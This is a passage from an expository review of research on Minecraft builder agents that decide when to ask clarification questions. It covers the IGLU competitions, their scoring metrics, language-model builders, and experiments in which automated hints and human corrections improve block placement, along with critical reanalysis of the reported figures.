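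Most of the 205 extra questions did not interrupt building. The program asked 135 of them where the human typed some other message, and 70 where the human built. If the table only separates building from typing, the program agrees with the human at 88% of points. It predicted fairly well when a person would type something, but poorly whether the message would be a clarification question. Some of this confusion matters little to the architect, because a human who types "like this?" also expects a reply.

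The training data may explain some of the extra questions. Because people seldom ask, Shi and colleagues resampled the training examples so that building, asking and other messages appeared equally often. There were 437 examples of asking and 3,709 of building, so each question must have appeared eight or nine times if they kept all the building examples. Otherwise, the network could have done well by hardly ever asking. But resampling meant that a third of the training examples called for a question, compared with about one in thirteen test examples.

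### What counts as a right answer

Shi and colleagues score a program against what one person did at each point, and people often guessed. They therefore mark the program wrong if it asks a question at any of the 418 building points that Jayannavar and colleagues' reviewers found unclear.

If a builder asked at all 418 unclear points and at the 163 points where the human asked, and matched the human everywhere else, only 163 of its 581 questions would count as right. That is a precision of 28%, lower than the real program's 34%. Its overall accuracy would be 80.5%, about the same as the real program's. Asking may not have been the best response at all 418 points, but the score still can't be used to distinguish a builder that recognises unclear instructions from one that asks at the wrong times.

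No architect answered the program's questions, so the experiment provides no evidence that asking led to better structures. Each test point starts from the recorded game, including everything the human builder had typed by then. If the program fails to ask about a colour where the human did ask, the next test point still includes the human's question and the architect's reply. The program loses one mark for a missed question, with no effect on later test points. It also loses one mark for an unnecessary question, however long the architect's reply would have been.

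### Doing both at once

In the third experiment, one program had to both choose a response and place the blocks. Its F1 over actions was 28.4, compared with 35.0 for the program that Shi and colleagues trained only to build, using the original data. The drop is nearly a fifth of the score, though they call it slight. The combined program was about as accurate with the blocks it placed (precision was 43.9, compared with 45.8), but it placed fewer of the ones the human did (recall was 20.9, compared with 28.3).

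The training settings may have contributed. Shi and colleagues gave the choice of action type a weight of 0.8 and the choices of cell and colour 0.1 each, so picking the right response counted for much more in training than putting a block in the right place. They also balanced the three responses again, which would make the program more likely to talk.

The percentages in the table of responses for this experiment probably describe the validation set, though Shi and colleagues present them as test results. Multiplying them by the sizes of the test set doesn't produce whole numbers of points. They do fit the validation set, which has 1,331 building points, 151 questions and 267 other messages, if one entry, 47.07%, is a slip for 43.07%. That correction would also bring the total for the points where the human said something else from 104% to 100%.

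On that reading, the combined program built at only 13 of the 151 points where the human had asked. But it also typed a message at 231 of the 1,331 points where the human had built, or 17%, which would account for many of the missing blocks. Of the 322 questions it asked, 92 matched human ones. The reported overall accuracy is 72.26%, lower than a program that always builds would get on either set.

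### Builders since 2024

Language models have since replaced purpose-built networks like these, making it easy to let the builder ask questions. In *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents*, Madge and Poesio (2024) prompted models to reply with a list of blocks in a fixed format and, optionally, a clarification question. On an evaluation from the IGLU competitions, GPT-4 was 37.6% accurate and GPT-3.5 34.4%, compared with 27.1% for the competition's baseline. The open models did worse, at 23.9% for the largest Llama 2 and 6.3% for Vicuna, partly because the smaller ones often broke the reply format.

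The evidence on questions comes from a single exchange. A tester typed a deliberately incomplete instruction, "place a block on the ground", and GPT-4 asked what colour the block should be and where it should go. The tester answered "red", which was enough for GPT-4 to proceed. Unlike the 2022 builder, GPT-4 could ask for the specific information it lacked without any training on the corpus. But the researchers did not count how often it asked or test whether the answers improved its building.

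The same researchers also tested building skill separately from the problem of unclear language. In *A LLM Benchmark based on the Minecraft Builder Dialog Agent Task*, Madge and Poesio (2024) used a program to write simple instructions of the kinds architects use in the corpus, and gave them to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model had to place a block at every position on the lowest three levels, put one on each side of an existing block while ignoring three others, and build rows, towers, cubes and rectangles. The table gives its scores when it answered directly and when it reasoned step by step.

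| Kind of instruction | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Position within the grid | 42.98 | 76.5 |
| Position next to an existing block | 82.02 | 95.8 |
| Simple shapes | 59.02 | 60.3 |

When the model answered directly, it often forgot to work out one of the three coordinates, and it confused north with south. Asking the architect would not have fixed either mistake, because the instruction already contained the answer. Reasoning helped a great deal with single positions but hardly at all with shapes.

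Builders have improved greatly on the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus itself. *BAP v2* reports scores for several builders that predict whole sequences of moves, both on the original test set and on a cleaned version without the unclear items. Nebula is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on the corpus. Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen gave GPT-4 worked examples instead. Llama-CRAFTS, Jayannavar and colleagues' own builder, is also based on Llama 3.

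| Builder | F1, original test | F1, cleaned test |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 network | 21.2 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 with worked examples | 39.0 | not given |
| Nebula | 39.2 | 47.0 |
| Llama-CRAFTS | not given | 53.0 |

Nebula scored 39.2, about the same as the 39.4 that Shi and colleagues reached two years earlier, but Nebula had to produce each sequence without seeing the human's earlier moves in it. The 2020 network's 21.2 is the fairer comparison. The cleaned test and its more lenient scoring of position raised the scores of both Nebula and the 2020 network by six to eight points.

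Llama-CRAFTS improved on Nebula because Jayannavar and colleagues both told the model where the builder stood and which way it faced, and trained it on artificial games full of spatial instructions. Adding the builder's position and direction alone raised the score from 47.0 to 47.6, and adding the artificial games alone raised it to 47.8. Adding both raised it to 52.5, and also giving the model a list of the blocks already standing brought it to 53.0.

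In some of the artificial games, the simulated architect leaves out a colour or a position on purpose, the simulated builder asks "What color?" or "Where?", and the architect answers. The model learns to predict the moves that follow, so it practises using answers but not deciding to ask. Jayannavar and colleagues suggest that the same data could help train a builder to choose between acting and speaking, though they did not train one.

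Llama-CRAFTS scores 81.2 on colour and action type alone and 53.8 on position alone. Like the 2020 network, it mainly fails at putting blocks in the right place.

The most recent building results come from *MineCEraft*, a harder task with 723 instructions for bridges, roofs, houses and similar structures. A program checks each result against the stated requirements. Many instructions leave details open, but any structure that meets the requirements passes, so a builder can fill the gaps as it likes without asking. GPT-5 mini met every pass-or-fail requirement on 39.6% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro on 38.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 26.6%. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering scored about 90% on a sample of 25 tasks. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made no measurable difference, but a prompt to consider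 the order of the blocks shortened the builder's path.

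## The IGLU competitions: when to ask, what to ask, and how to build

The 2022 builder in the previous section had only 437 recorded questions to learn from. Researchers from Microsoft, Meta and several universities collected more than a thousand for two public contests at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. They named the contests IGLU, short for Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment. They wanted a builder that follows instructions and asks questions when it needs to, but they tested those two abilities separately.

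### The 2021 contest

*NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2021) set out three tasks: creating a program that plays the architect, a "silent" builder that follows instructions but can't ask about them, and an "interactive" builder that can ask the architect for more information when in doubt. The organizers postponed the interactive builder task to later years "due to difficulty", according to their account of the first contest, *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022).

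The two remaining tasks were hard. No team beat the baseline architect program, which the organisers had taken from Narayan-Chen and colleagues. Among the silent builders, the winner reached a completion rate of 0.365 and the runner-up 0.34, where 1 means that every cell matches the target. The winning program was little more than a builder that moved at random and usually chose blocks in colours mentioned in the conversation. Three judges who watched paired videos of the top two builders also preferred the winner's by a wide margin.

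In 2021, the organisers took the best score that a builder reached at any moment of an attempt, and a program that keeps placing and breaking blocks will have a few of them right at some point. Kiseleva and colleagues wrote in their plan for the second contest that this had favoured random behaviour, and they switched to scoring the blocks that stood at the end. They also wrote a new simulator, which ran 85 times faster than the old one when it didn't have to draw pictures. The biggest change was to the language task, in which the 2022 teams worked on a builder's questions instead of writing an architect's instructions.

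### One worker builds, another decides whether to ask

The organisers had collected the 2021 games through a crowdsourcing site, and the median finished game took 59 minutes, compared with an average of under nine in the original corpus. To get more data in less time, they reduced the game to one exchange between two workers who never met.

The first worker received a half-built structure from the 2021 games and built whatever they liked for one minute. They then described what they had done as an instruction for someone else. The second worker read the instruction and either carried it out or marked it as unclear and wrote a question. The software put a compass on the ground, recorded which side the first worker had viewed the blocks from, and started the second worker facing the same way. This removed some of the confusion over left and right that players had in the original game.

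*Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* reports 8,136 instructions, averaging 18 words. The second workers marked 1,056 of them (12.98%) as unclear and wrote a question for each. Some instructions left out information. For "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally", a worker asked "Which color blocks?", and for "break three blue blocks and place two green ones", a worker asked where the green ones should go. Other instructions became unclear only when the worker looked at the blocks. One was to destroy "the 3 stacked red blocks on the east side", but the stack had four, so the worker asked which three to destroy.

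The 13% probably underestimates how many instructions had gaps. If a worker filled a gap by guessing and then built something, the instruction counted as clear. The organisers also deleted instructions of fewer than five words, which are more likely to lack a colour or a position, and discarded submissions in which a worker marked an instruction as unclear without writing a question. In the original corpus, reviewers could not tell what the builder should do next at about a quarter of the building points, but those were parts of longer conversations, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

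A researcher could count how often people guessed right by comparing the second worker's blocks with the first worker's, which show what the instruction meant. The contest did not use this comparison.

### When to ask

In the first half of the question track, a program read an instruction and the state of the board and predicted whether the worker had marked the instruction as unclear. Accuracy would be a poor measure because the test set has 1,129 clear instructions and 164 unclear ones, so a program that always answers "clear" would be right 87.3% of the time.

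The organisers instead used the macro-averaged F1. They calculated one F1 score for finding the clear instructions and another for finding the unclear ones, then took the plain average, so the small group counts as much as the large one. For the program that always answers "clear", the calculation is:

- Clear instructions: precision is 1,129/1,293, or 0.873, and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.932.
- Unclear instructions: the program finds none of them, so F1 is 0.
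- Average: (0.932 + 0) / 2 = 0.466.

A program that always asks would do much worse, at 0.113. The organisers' baseline, Google's language model BERT with extra training on the IGLU instructions, scored 0.732. The best entry scored 0.766.

The score of 0.766 overstates how well a builder chooses when to ask, because the clear instructions are easy to score well on. Suppose a program asks about 160 of the test instructions and 96 of those are unclear. Its F1 is 0.593 for the unclear instructions and 0.942 for the clear ones, and the average is 0.767. It would ask the architect 64 needless questions and miss 68 of the 164 unclear instructions. The winners' mixture of needless and missed questions may have been different, since a program that asks more or less often can get the same average.

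No program could have scored close to 1, because people reached only "fair" agreement about which instructions were unclear, as described in the first section. A program can't reliably predict a label that depends on which worker read the instruction.

### What to ask

The second half of the track was about what to ask. The organisers first planned to have programs write questions and to score them by how closely their wording matched the worker's question. They later decided instead to give programs a pool of worker-written questions to rank for each unclear instruction. Mohanty and colleagues explain that finding a fitting question is easier than writing one, and that generated questions are hard to grade because several different ones may be good.

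The organisers scored programs by mean reciprocal rank with a cut-off at 20 (MRR@20). For each unclear instruction, they checked where the program had ranked the question that the second worker asked. First place earned 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3, and so on to 1/20 for twentieth place. Anything lower earned 0. The score was the average over these instructions. A program that ranked the right questions for four instructions 1st, 2nd, 5th and 31st would score (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0) / 4, or 0.425.

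Only one question counted as right for each instruction, so ranking still had the grading problem it was supposed to avoid. Suppose the worker asked "Which color blocks?" and the program ranks another worker's question, "What color should I use?", first and the right one second. The program gets half a point, although the architect would have given the same answer to both questions. Most questions were about the same few things, such as color and direction, so the pool probably held many near-duplicates. The scores therefore understate how often a program found a question worth asking, but nobody measured by how much.

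### How the organisers picked the winners

Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* how the two scores decided the winners of the 2022 contest. They divided the F1 scale into bands, with limits at 0.35, 0.5, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.9. Teams in the same band counted as equal on when to ask, so their ranking scores decided their order. This was meant to make teams work on both halves of the track.

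| Team | What to ask (MRR@20) | When to ask (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| craftsmanfly | 0.596 | 0.751 |
| try1try | 0.592 | 0.766 |
| FelipeB | 0.550 | 0.761 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.341 | 0.732 |

All three winning teams had F1 scores in the band from 0.75 to 0.85, so craftsmanfly came first because of its ranking score. Its F1 was the lowest of the three, only 0.001 above the bottom of the band. A slightly lower F1 would have put it in the baseline's band and behind the other two teams.

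The differences in F1 were small enough to be luck. A leaderboard from the contest lists seven teams between 0.751 and 0.766. For the example program that asked 160 questions, replacing one needless question with a needed one raises the average by about 0.0035, so about four such replacements would close the gap between the seventh team and the first. The three winning teams also submitted between 39 and 74 entries each, and a team that keeps the best of dozens of results benefits from chance. The bands were sensible in that they kept the organisers from rewarding such small differences, except between teams just on either side of a limit.

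The ranking scores differed much more. Nineteen teams improved on the baseline's F1 but only ten on its MRR@20, which the best team raised from 0.341 to 0.596. Kiseleva and colleagues conclude that choosing a question is harder than deciding to ask one. An equally good explanation is that the ranking baseline, BM25, was weak. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare ones. A question about something missing from an instruction shares few words with it. "Which color blocks?" shares only "blocks" with the instruction that prompted it, because the instruction didn't mention colour.

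### Describing the blocks in words

Most of the winning programs were fine-tuned language models, which take text as input, but the organisers' data described the half-built structure as a grid of cells. Several teams turned the grid into sentences and put them in front of the instruction. *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* gives an example that begins "There are 4 levels. There are 15 different blocks" and lists how many blocks of each colour are on each level. With these sentences added, the BERT classifier's F1 rose from 0.732 to 0.761.

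The description helps with some kinds of unclear instruction. If it lists four red blocks and the instruction is to destroy three, the program can learn that such a mismatch often leads to a question. But the description doesn't give the blocks' positions within a level, so a program given only the counts can't detect when two purple blocks are equally far to the right. That tie led a worker to ask, "Which one of the rightmost blocks should be removed?"

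Shi, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions*, kept the block positions by giving their program the colour of each of the 1,089 cells. They reused their builder's design from the previous section but replaced its output with a single number, the probability that the instruction needs a question. The program scored 0.757, the third-highest F1 on the leaderboard, but did no better than the one given a list of colour counts. Either positions mattered little for predicting when workers would ask, or the network could not learn to use them from about 6,800 training examples, fewer than 900 of them unclear.

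Their ranking results were more surprising, because BM25 beat neural networks built for search. Shi and colleagues tuned BM25's settings, ignored capital letters and punctuation, and added a rule for questions that shared no words with the instruction. The rule put the shortest of these first, on the reasoning that short questions are general and fit many instructions. This gave an MRR@20 of 0.388. A neural network that compares the meaning of the instruction with the meaning of each question scored only 0.222. Using a second network to re-order its results raised the score to 0.280, and re-ordering BM25's results gave 0.306. Those networks had learned to match a search query with a passage that answers it, whereas a clarification question points to information that is missing.

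Teams that trained their own ranking models on the IGLU pairs did much better. The best method in *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* scored 0.596, matching craftsmanfly's score. It turns the instruction and each question into lists of numbers. Training moves an instruction's list closer to the list for its own question and further from those for unrelated questions. The method also puts one sentence about the board, such as "There are nine green blocks", before each instruction. The sentence covers only one randomly chosen colour, because this worked better on new instructions than listing the whole inventory.

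Because there were so few unclear examples, the teams put much of their effort into expanding the training data. They swapped colours and synonyms, cut long instructions into pieces, and trained their models on related material, including the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. Some also used adversarial training, which shifts a model's inputs slightly in the direction that most increases its error, to keep it from relying on accidental details.

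Another method relied on the right question being somewhere in the pool. It removed questions that mentioned a colour found neither in the instruction nor on the board. This raised the ranking score, but a builder that writes its own question has no pool to filter.

### The building track

In the other track, a program moved around the building area in the first person and placed or removed blocks to match an instruction. It received a small image of what was in front of it, its stock of blocks and a compass reading. Each task began with some blocks already in place and the conversation that had led to them. The organisers ran every entry twice on each of 96 unseen tasks.

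They calculated F1 only over the blocks the program had to add or remove, so a builder that placed nothing would score 0. This is stricter than the block F1 in the first section's example, which also counted blocks from earlier turns.

The organisers supplied a baseline with three parts. A language model, T5, converted the conversation into a list of commands such as "put yellow 1 upper", which a small program turned into a plan of the finished structure. Fixed rules ordered the blocks from bottom to top and left to right. The third part then moved to each position and placed or removed one block. It had learned to do this through reinforcement learning, by trial and error with rewards for placing blocks near the right spot.

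| Builder | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Iglu | 0.254 | 0.331 | 0.264 |
| FelipeB | 0.178 | 0.335 | 0.153 |
| Chuang | 0.156 | 0.303 | 0.138 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 0.256 | 0.134 |

Happy Iglu, a team from Kakao Brain, won by a clear margin. It trained one network, rather than the three parts, to go straight from the picture and the instruction to the next movement. The network kept a memory of what it had seen, because a builder facing one way can't see the blocks behind it. During training, the network also had to reconstruct the whole grid from that memory, and the part of the system that judged the builder's progress could see both the real grid and the target, but the builder could not.

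The other two teams improved only the language part of the baseline. FelipeB replaced T5 with PEGASUS, a model trained to summarise texts. The commands' BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a text matches a reference, rose from 0.3 to 0.95, but the F1 of the finished buildings rose only from 0.150 to 0.178. If the 0.95 is right, the builder had almost perfect commands and still got most of the blocks wrong. But the set FelipeB used for checking included some altered copies of the training examples, so the language part was probably worse than it looked. Chuang treated the grid as a short video, with one frame for each slice of the structure, and used a video-generating model to produce the blocks from the instruction. This did better than T5 in the team's own tests, but on the hidden tasks it scored only 0.156 against the baseline's 0.150.

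There is separate evidence that moving and placing blocks was a problem in itself. In their plan for the contest, Kiseleva and colleagues gave a version of the block-placing program the exact layout of the target, so it had no language to misread. It handled single blocks correctly in almost 90% of attempts but finished whole structures in only 25%. At 90% per block, a structure of 13 blocks comes out perfectly about a quarter of the time. Two teams avoided the difficulty by parking their builder in a corner and running a fixed series of moves that ignored the picture, and the organisers disqualified them for exploiting a feature of the simulator.

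These scores are for programs from 2022. By 2024, Madge and Poesio's GPT-4 builder had beaten the baseline on an evaluation from the competitions (see the previous section), and the section on *Build What I Mean* includes a 2026 result for a language model on 500 IGLU tasks. These models usually write out a list of blocks and don't have to walk to them, so a higher score doesn't mean they would have won the original track. They may also have seen the test data, which the organisers published, so Mohanty and colleagues recommend collecting new test items. The question track is also dated, because there is less reason to pick a question from a stored pool when a current language model can write its own. GPT-4 did this in Madge and Poesio's exchange about a missing colour.

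### Questions without answers

The organisers drew their contest as a flow chart in which a program first decides whether the instruction is clear. If it is, the builder carries it out, and if not, the program asks a question. In their plan, Kiseleva and colleagues wrote that successful solutions to the two tracks could later be combined into one system, which would give the builder both the original instruction and its clarification. Nobody combined them during the contest. Teams in the question track submitted programs that judged instructions and ranked questions but placed no blocks, and the builders submitted in the other track could not ask questions.

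A score in the question track measures how well a program predicts what one crowdsourcing worker did, much as the 2022 builder's scores measured agreement with one human player. A good score is therefore no evidence that asking led to a better building. The collection procedure didn't have the first worker answer the second, so the data contain a thousand questions and no replies. A researcher could work out many of the replies from the blocks the first worker placed, which would show the right colour if the question was about colour. The next section covers later experiments on IGLU data that gave a builder extra help.

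Joining the two tracks in 2022 would have shown little anyway, because the builders were too weak. If 13% of instructions were unclear, and the winning builder scored 0 on those and its usual 0.254 on the rest, its average would be 0.22. Perfect questions and answers about every unclear instruction would raise that to 0.254, a gain of about 0.03. A builder that scored 0.9 on clear instructions would gain almost 0.12, because it could make better use of the answers. Most of the points lost in 2022 had nothing to do with unclear language.

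The contest also did not account for the effort of answering a question. The F1 score for when to ask counts a needless question as the same error whether the architect could answer in one word or had to explain a whole structure. It also treats failing to ask about one block the same as failing to ask about twenty.

### People play with the builders

The organisers had promised in 2021 to pair people with the trained builders. *IDAT*, the dataset and toolkit that Mohanty and colleagues published in 2024, describes how they did it. They connected the 2022 builders to a Minecraft server and recruited people on the same crowdsourcing site to play the architect. The architect saw the target structure and wrote an instruction, and the builder acted until it ended its turn or ran out of steps. They took turns until the architect declared the structure finished or gave up. Each person played the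 same task with two builders, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one.

There were 45 such comparisons among three builders.

| Builder | F1 in the 2022 contest | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Iglu | 0.254 | 17 of 30 |
| FelipeB | 0.178 | 13 of 32 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 15 of 28 |

Mohanty and colleagues see a correlation between people's choices and the contest scores, but warn that it may not generalise. The evidence for it is thin. People chose the contest winner most often, in 17 of its 30 comparisons, but a fair coin would come up heads at least that often about 29% of the time. The other two builders finished in the reverse of their contest order, with the baseline ahead of the entry that had improved on it. Forty-five comparisons are too few to settle whether F1 predicts what people prefer.

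The players' comments are more informative than their votes. No builder completed a task or met the players' expectations. All three sometimes ended their turn without doing anything, got either the colour or the place wrong, or followed the first few instructions and then began acting at random. One player reported that a builder had placed three blue blocks as requested, but facing the wrong way. When the player asked for a correction, the builder began placing and destroying blocks at random.

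In the human games, a wrong guess was easy to fix because the architect typed a few words and the builder moved the blocks. That only works if the builder can follow a correction. With these builders, a wrong guess could ruin the whole game for the player, and a question would not have helped someone who had already said which way the row should face. Mohanty and colleagues also noticed that players wrote very specific instructions when correcting mistakes, and that F1 on the prepared tasks did not capture how the builders handled those instructions.

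The *IDAT* games still did not test the interactive builder planned in 2021. The server passed chat messages between the players, but the three builders could only move, look around, and place or break blocks. When an instruction was unclear, they had to guess.

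## Builders that received help during IGLU tasks

The IGLU contests collected about a thousand questions but no answers, so they could not show whether an answer improves a build. In *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (2024), Mehta, Teruel and colleagues gave a builder extra information about IGLU instructions and measured how close its blocks came to the target. They also made a version that decides when to ask for the information.

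### Four kinds of help

The builder is BART-base, a small language model from Facebook. It reads the architect's messages and a text description of the blocks already in place, then writes a sentence about where the new blocks go. A program converts the sentence into coordinates, so the builder never has to move through the world. Mehta and colleagues trained it on 8,736 examples from multi-turn IGLU games and tested it on 1,238. The test instructions required an average of 3.40 blocks.

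Each kind of help is a fixed sentence with one gap to fill.

| Help | The paper's name | Example | Needs a first attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Restrictive | "Place the block in the upper left region" | No |
| Number | Length-based | "You should place 3 blocks" | No |
| Direction | Corrective | "Place the block more to the right" | Yes |
| Mistakes | Mistake-based | "You placed 2 blocks incorrectly" | Yes |

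There are eight regions, four in the centre of the board and four around it. In a trial on a smaller dataset, eight regions did slightly better than four, and sixteen did worse than either.

All of this help was automated. In the main experiment, software looked up the correct answer, filled the gap and added the sentence to the text the builder reads.

### One instruction with and without help

In the invented round from the start of this report, the architect types "put a row of three next to the tower" and wants a yellow row on the right. Suppose the builder, without help, places three red blocks in front of the tower.

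Mehta and colleagues score such an attempt by averaging the squared distance from each placed block to the nearest block in the target, then multiplying by one plus the error in the number of blocks. Counting only the new row, the nearest target cell is the one directly to the right of the tower, and the three squared distances are 2, 5 and 10, which average 5.67. The builder placed the right number of blocks, so the score is 5.67. With only the first two blocks, it would be 3.5 × 2, or 7. A builder that places nothing scores 100.

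Direction help would be "Place the block more to the right". This leaves out how far, so the builder might shift the whole row one cell, which lowers the distance only to 4.67 and leaves every block in the wrong place, or it might start the row on the tower's right side, which lowers the distance to 0. Region help could also put the builder on the correct side, but if the tower stands near the middle of the board, the row may begin in a central region and end in an outer one. Number help repeats information from the instruction. Mistake help ("You placed 3 blocks incorrectly") rules out the first attempt without suggesting another.

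None of the four can show the builder that the row is yellow. The paper defines the distance score using only positions, so a red row on the right would get a perfect score.

### Gains from correct help

The table shows averages over the test instructions. The second score, the IGLU reward, is the overlap measure that the 2022 contest used in training. It is roughly a count of matching blocks, so the unaided builder's 1.26 means it got a little over a third of the 3.40 blocks right. In the "self-generated" columns, the builder used its own predictions of the help, as described below.

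| Help | Reward, correct help | Reward, self-generated | Distance, correct help | Distance, self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.26 | 12.64 | 12.64 |
| Region | 1.39 | 1.38 | 11.64 | 10.62 |
| Number | 1.32 | 0.92 | 18.93 | 29.13 |
| Direction | 1.66 | 1.74 | 11.66 | 5.10 |
| Mistakes | 1.46 | 1.67 | 16.18 | 11.39 |

Correct help raised the reward in all four cases. Direction help raised it most, by 0.40, or 32%. Individual rewards vary widely (the standard deviation is about 1.5), so with 1,238 test instructions a gain below about 0.12 may be due to chance. The 0.06 gain from number help is below that threshold, and the 0.13 gain from region help is borderline.

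Mehta and colleagues write that all four kinds of help also improved the distance, but in their figures it got worse with number help and mistake help. They also put the reward gain from mistake help at about 25%, while in their table it is 16%. A few very bad outputs dominate the average distance, since its standard deviation for the unaided builder is 51.75, four times the average.

The builder often failed to follow the help it received. It followed the stated number only 61% of the time, even though this requires no spatial understanding, and the stated direction 62% of the time. Mehta and colleagues attribute many of the poor results to the weak builder, because a hint doesn't help if the builder has not understood the instruction at all. They chose BART-base because they lacked the computing power for a stronger model.

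### Help the builder generated itself

Mehta and colleagues then replaced the correct help with predictions at test time. For each kind of help, they trained another copy of BART-base to predict it from the conversation and the blocks. They still trained the builder on correct help.

The predictions were right 70% of the time for mistakes, 62% for region, 40% for number and 30% for direction. With four possible directions, random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Yet self-generated direction help gave the best scores in the experiment, better than correct direction help. The average distance fell from 12.64 to 5.10.

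Mehta and colleagues suggest that a wrong hint does little harm because it mostly comes on instructions the builder would have got wrong anyway, while a correct hint may confuse the builder by requiring a large change. This could explain why wrong hints were harmless, but not how hints that were wrong 70% of the time raised the reward by 38%.

Any sentence stating a direction, right or wrong, may prompt the builder to place more blocks, and this could explain the gain. With self-generated direction help, the builder placed 3.28 blocks on average, up from 2.56 when unaided and close to the correct 3.40. The standard deviation of the distance fell to 9.10, which is possible only if fewer than 1% of the builder's outputs were empty. A run with randomly chosen directions would test this explanation, but Mehta and colleagues don't report one.

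Correct answers scored clearly higher than the builder's own guesses only for number help (1.32 versus 0.92). For region help, the two scored almost the same, and for direction and mistakes, the guesses scored higher.

### Turning confusion into questions

The version that asks questions uses the same predicted hints to detect confusion. It first builds without help. It then predicts each of the four kinds of help, builds again with each one, and measures how much the result differs from the first build. If the largest difference exceeds a set threshold, the builder asks about that kind of help, using a question from a prepared list. Otherwise it keeps its first build.

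In the invented round, a region hint might move all three blocks from the front of the tower to the right, while the other hints change little, so the builder would ask about the region. The idea is that if a hint changes the build a lot, the build depended on something the builder did not know.

This measures sensitivity to hints, which is not the same as confusion. If the builder misreads an instruction and no hint changes what it builds, it doesn't ask a question. It may also ask about a clear instruction because a wrong guess at the number of blocks changed the build, and it guesses that number wrong 60% of the time.

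The builder also can't ask about colour, one of the most common subjects of the questions IGLU workers wrote. It has a better chance with this instruction from Mohanty and colleagues' data: "Facing north and purple-green blocks will be arranged one by one". The worker asked where exactly the blocks should go, which a region would partly answer.

Nobody read or answered the builder's questions; when it asked one, software supplied the correct help. The average reward was 1.29 with questions and 1.26 without, a difference well within chance. The distance was slightly worse with questions, at 13.07 compared with 12.64. Mehta and colleagues describe the result as an improvement, but add that the model can't always identify when it needs help. They don't report how often it asked, so readers can't calculate how many questions a user would have answered for the 0.03 gain in reward.

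The result and the gains from correct help in the table depend on correct answers at test time. Only the self-generated scores come from a builder that had no access to the correct answer during the test, and those scores involve no user.

### What each kind of help costs the user

The four kinds of help all take one to three words to type, but they require different amounts of attention. For region or number help, the architect only has to look at the target structure. Direction help, such as "right", also requires watching the attempt and comparing it with the target. To count mistakes, the architect has to check every block, and could name the wrong ones with little more effort. An open reply such as "yellow, on the right" is as short as most of these hints and also gives the color, which none of them can.

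*Improving Natural Language Interaction with Robots Using Advice* (Mehta and Goldwasser, 2019) compared effort with accuracy more directly in an earlier experiment. The task was simpler: a program reads one instruction and predicts which block to move and where to put it. The experiment tested four ways of advising the program, in order of decreasing effort for the user. The table shows the average error in the block's final position, in block lengths.

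| Advice | What the user does | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 3.50 |
| Region | Names the correct quarter of the board when the prediction is in the wrong one | 2.19 |
| Direction | Says up, down, left or right | 3.06 |
| Retry | Says only that the prediction is wrong | 3.14 |
| Self-generated | Nothing | 3.26 |

After a "retry", the program moves to the region it ranks as second most likely. In the self-generated version shown here, it makes a first prediction, draws a region around it and predicts again within that region.

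The program was more accurate when the user gave it more information. Naming the region cut the error by 37%, and the program would have needed that help on 395 of 720 test examples, or 55%. A "retry" improved on the best version without a user by only 0.12 block lengths, a small gain for checking every prediction. But software again simulated the user from the correct answer, and it never named a wrong region or missed an error.

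Region advice helped more than direction advice in 2019 but less on the IGLU tasks. This may be because the 2019 program placed a single block, which a region describes well, whereas most IGLU instructions involve several blocks. The 2019 program also had a component trained beforehand to understand advice. Without that component, region advice reduced the error only slightly, to 3.43.

Because real users would not write in templates, Mehta and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the region sentences in 25 ways per region and then identify the region from each rewording. Its accuracy ranged from 81% to 95% across the regions with reported figures. They did not run the builder on ChatGPT's answers, and a person directing a builder may be vaguer than a language model paraphrasing a clear sentence.

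### Corrections written by people

For *Repairs in a Block World*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024) had crowdsourcing workers tell a simulated robot which block to move on a table of identical blank blocks. By design, the robot pointed to a wrong block or place about 30% of the time, and the workers corrected it in their own words. The researchers then gave the conversations to language models that can read images, and to 22 people who played the robot's role.

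On the conversations that people also attempted, GPT-4o picked the right block 26% of the time from an instruction alone and 50% of the time when the conversation included a correction. People's accuracy rose from 68% to 75%. A smaller model, LLaVA, reached 60% with corrections after special training. Corrections also reduced GPT-4o's average error in predicting the block's position from 4.30 to 2.58 block lengths, slightly better than people's 2.77, but did not help LLaVA with position.

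Corrections in ordinary language can therefore help a language model a great deal, even without a template. The smaller models sometimes misused them. Idefics2 tended to over-correct, so when told "right" it could move its choice to the far right of the table. Mehta and colleagues suspected similar confusion in their own builder after it received correct direction help.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better, but correct feedback does not guarantee a better build even with a newer model. *How Far Are Vision-Language Models from Constructing the Real World?* (2026) describes a test in which software compared a model's partly built house with the target after every step and reported the visual similarity. Claude Opus 4.5 responded inconsistently to this feedback on four similar barns, and a revision could bring the build closer to the target or move it further away.

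In Sarzotti and colleagues' games between two copies of Mistral, the architect often noticed the builder's mistakes and suggested fixes. The study included no games without corrections, so the low scores don't show whether the corrections helped.

*Brick-Composer* (2026) describes a method that needs no user. A simulator carries out the model's placement, and the model then receives a picture of the result and a prompt to revise. The picture shows only the result of the model's own choice, whereas direction help gives information about the correct answer.

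### Newer models that ask for the missing detail

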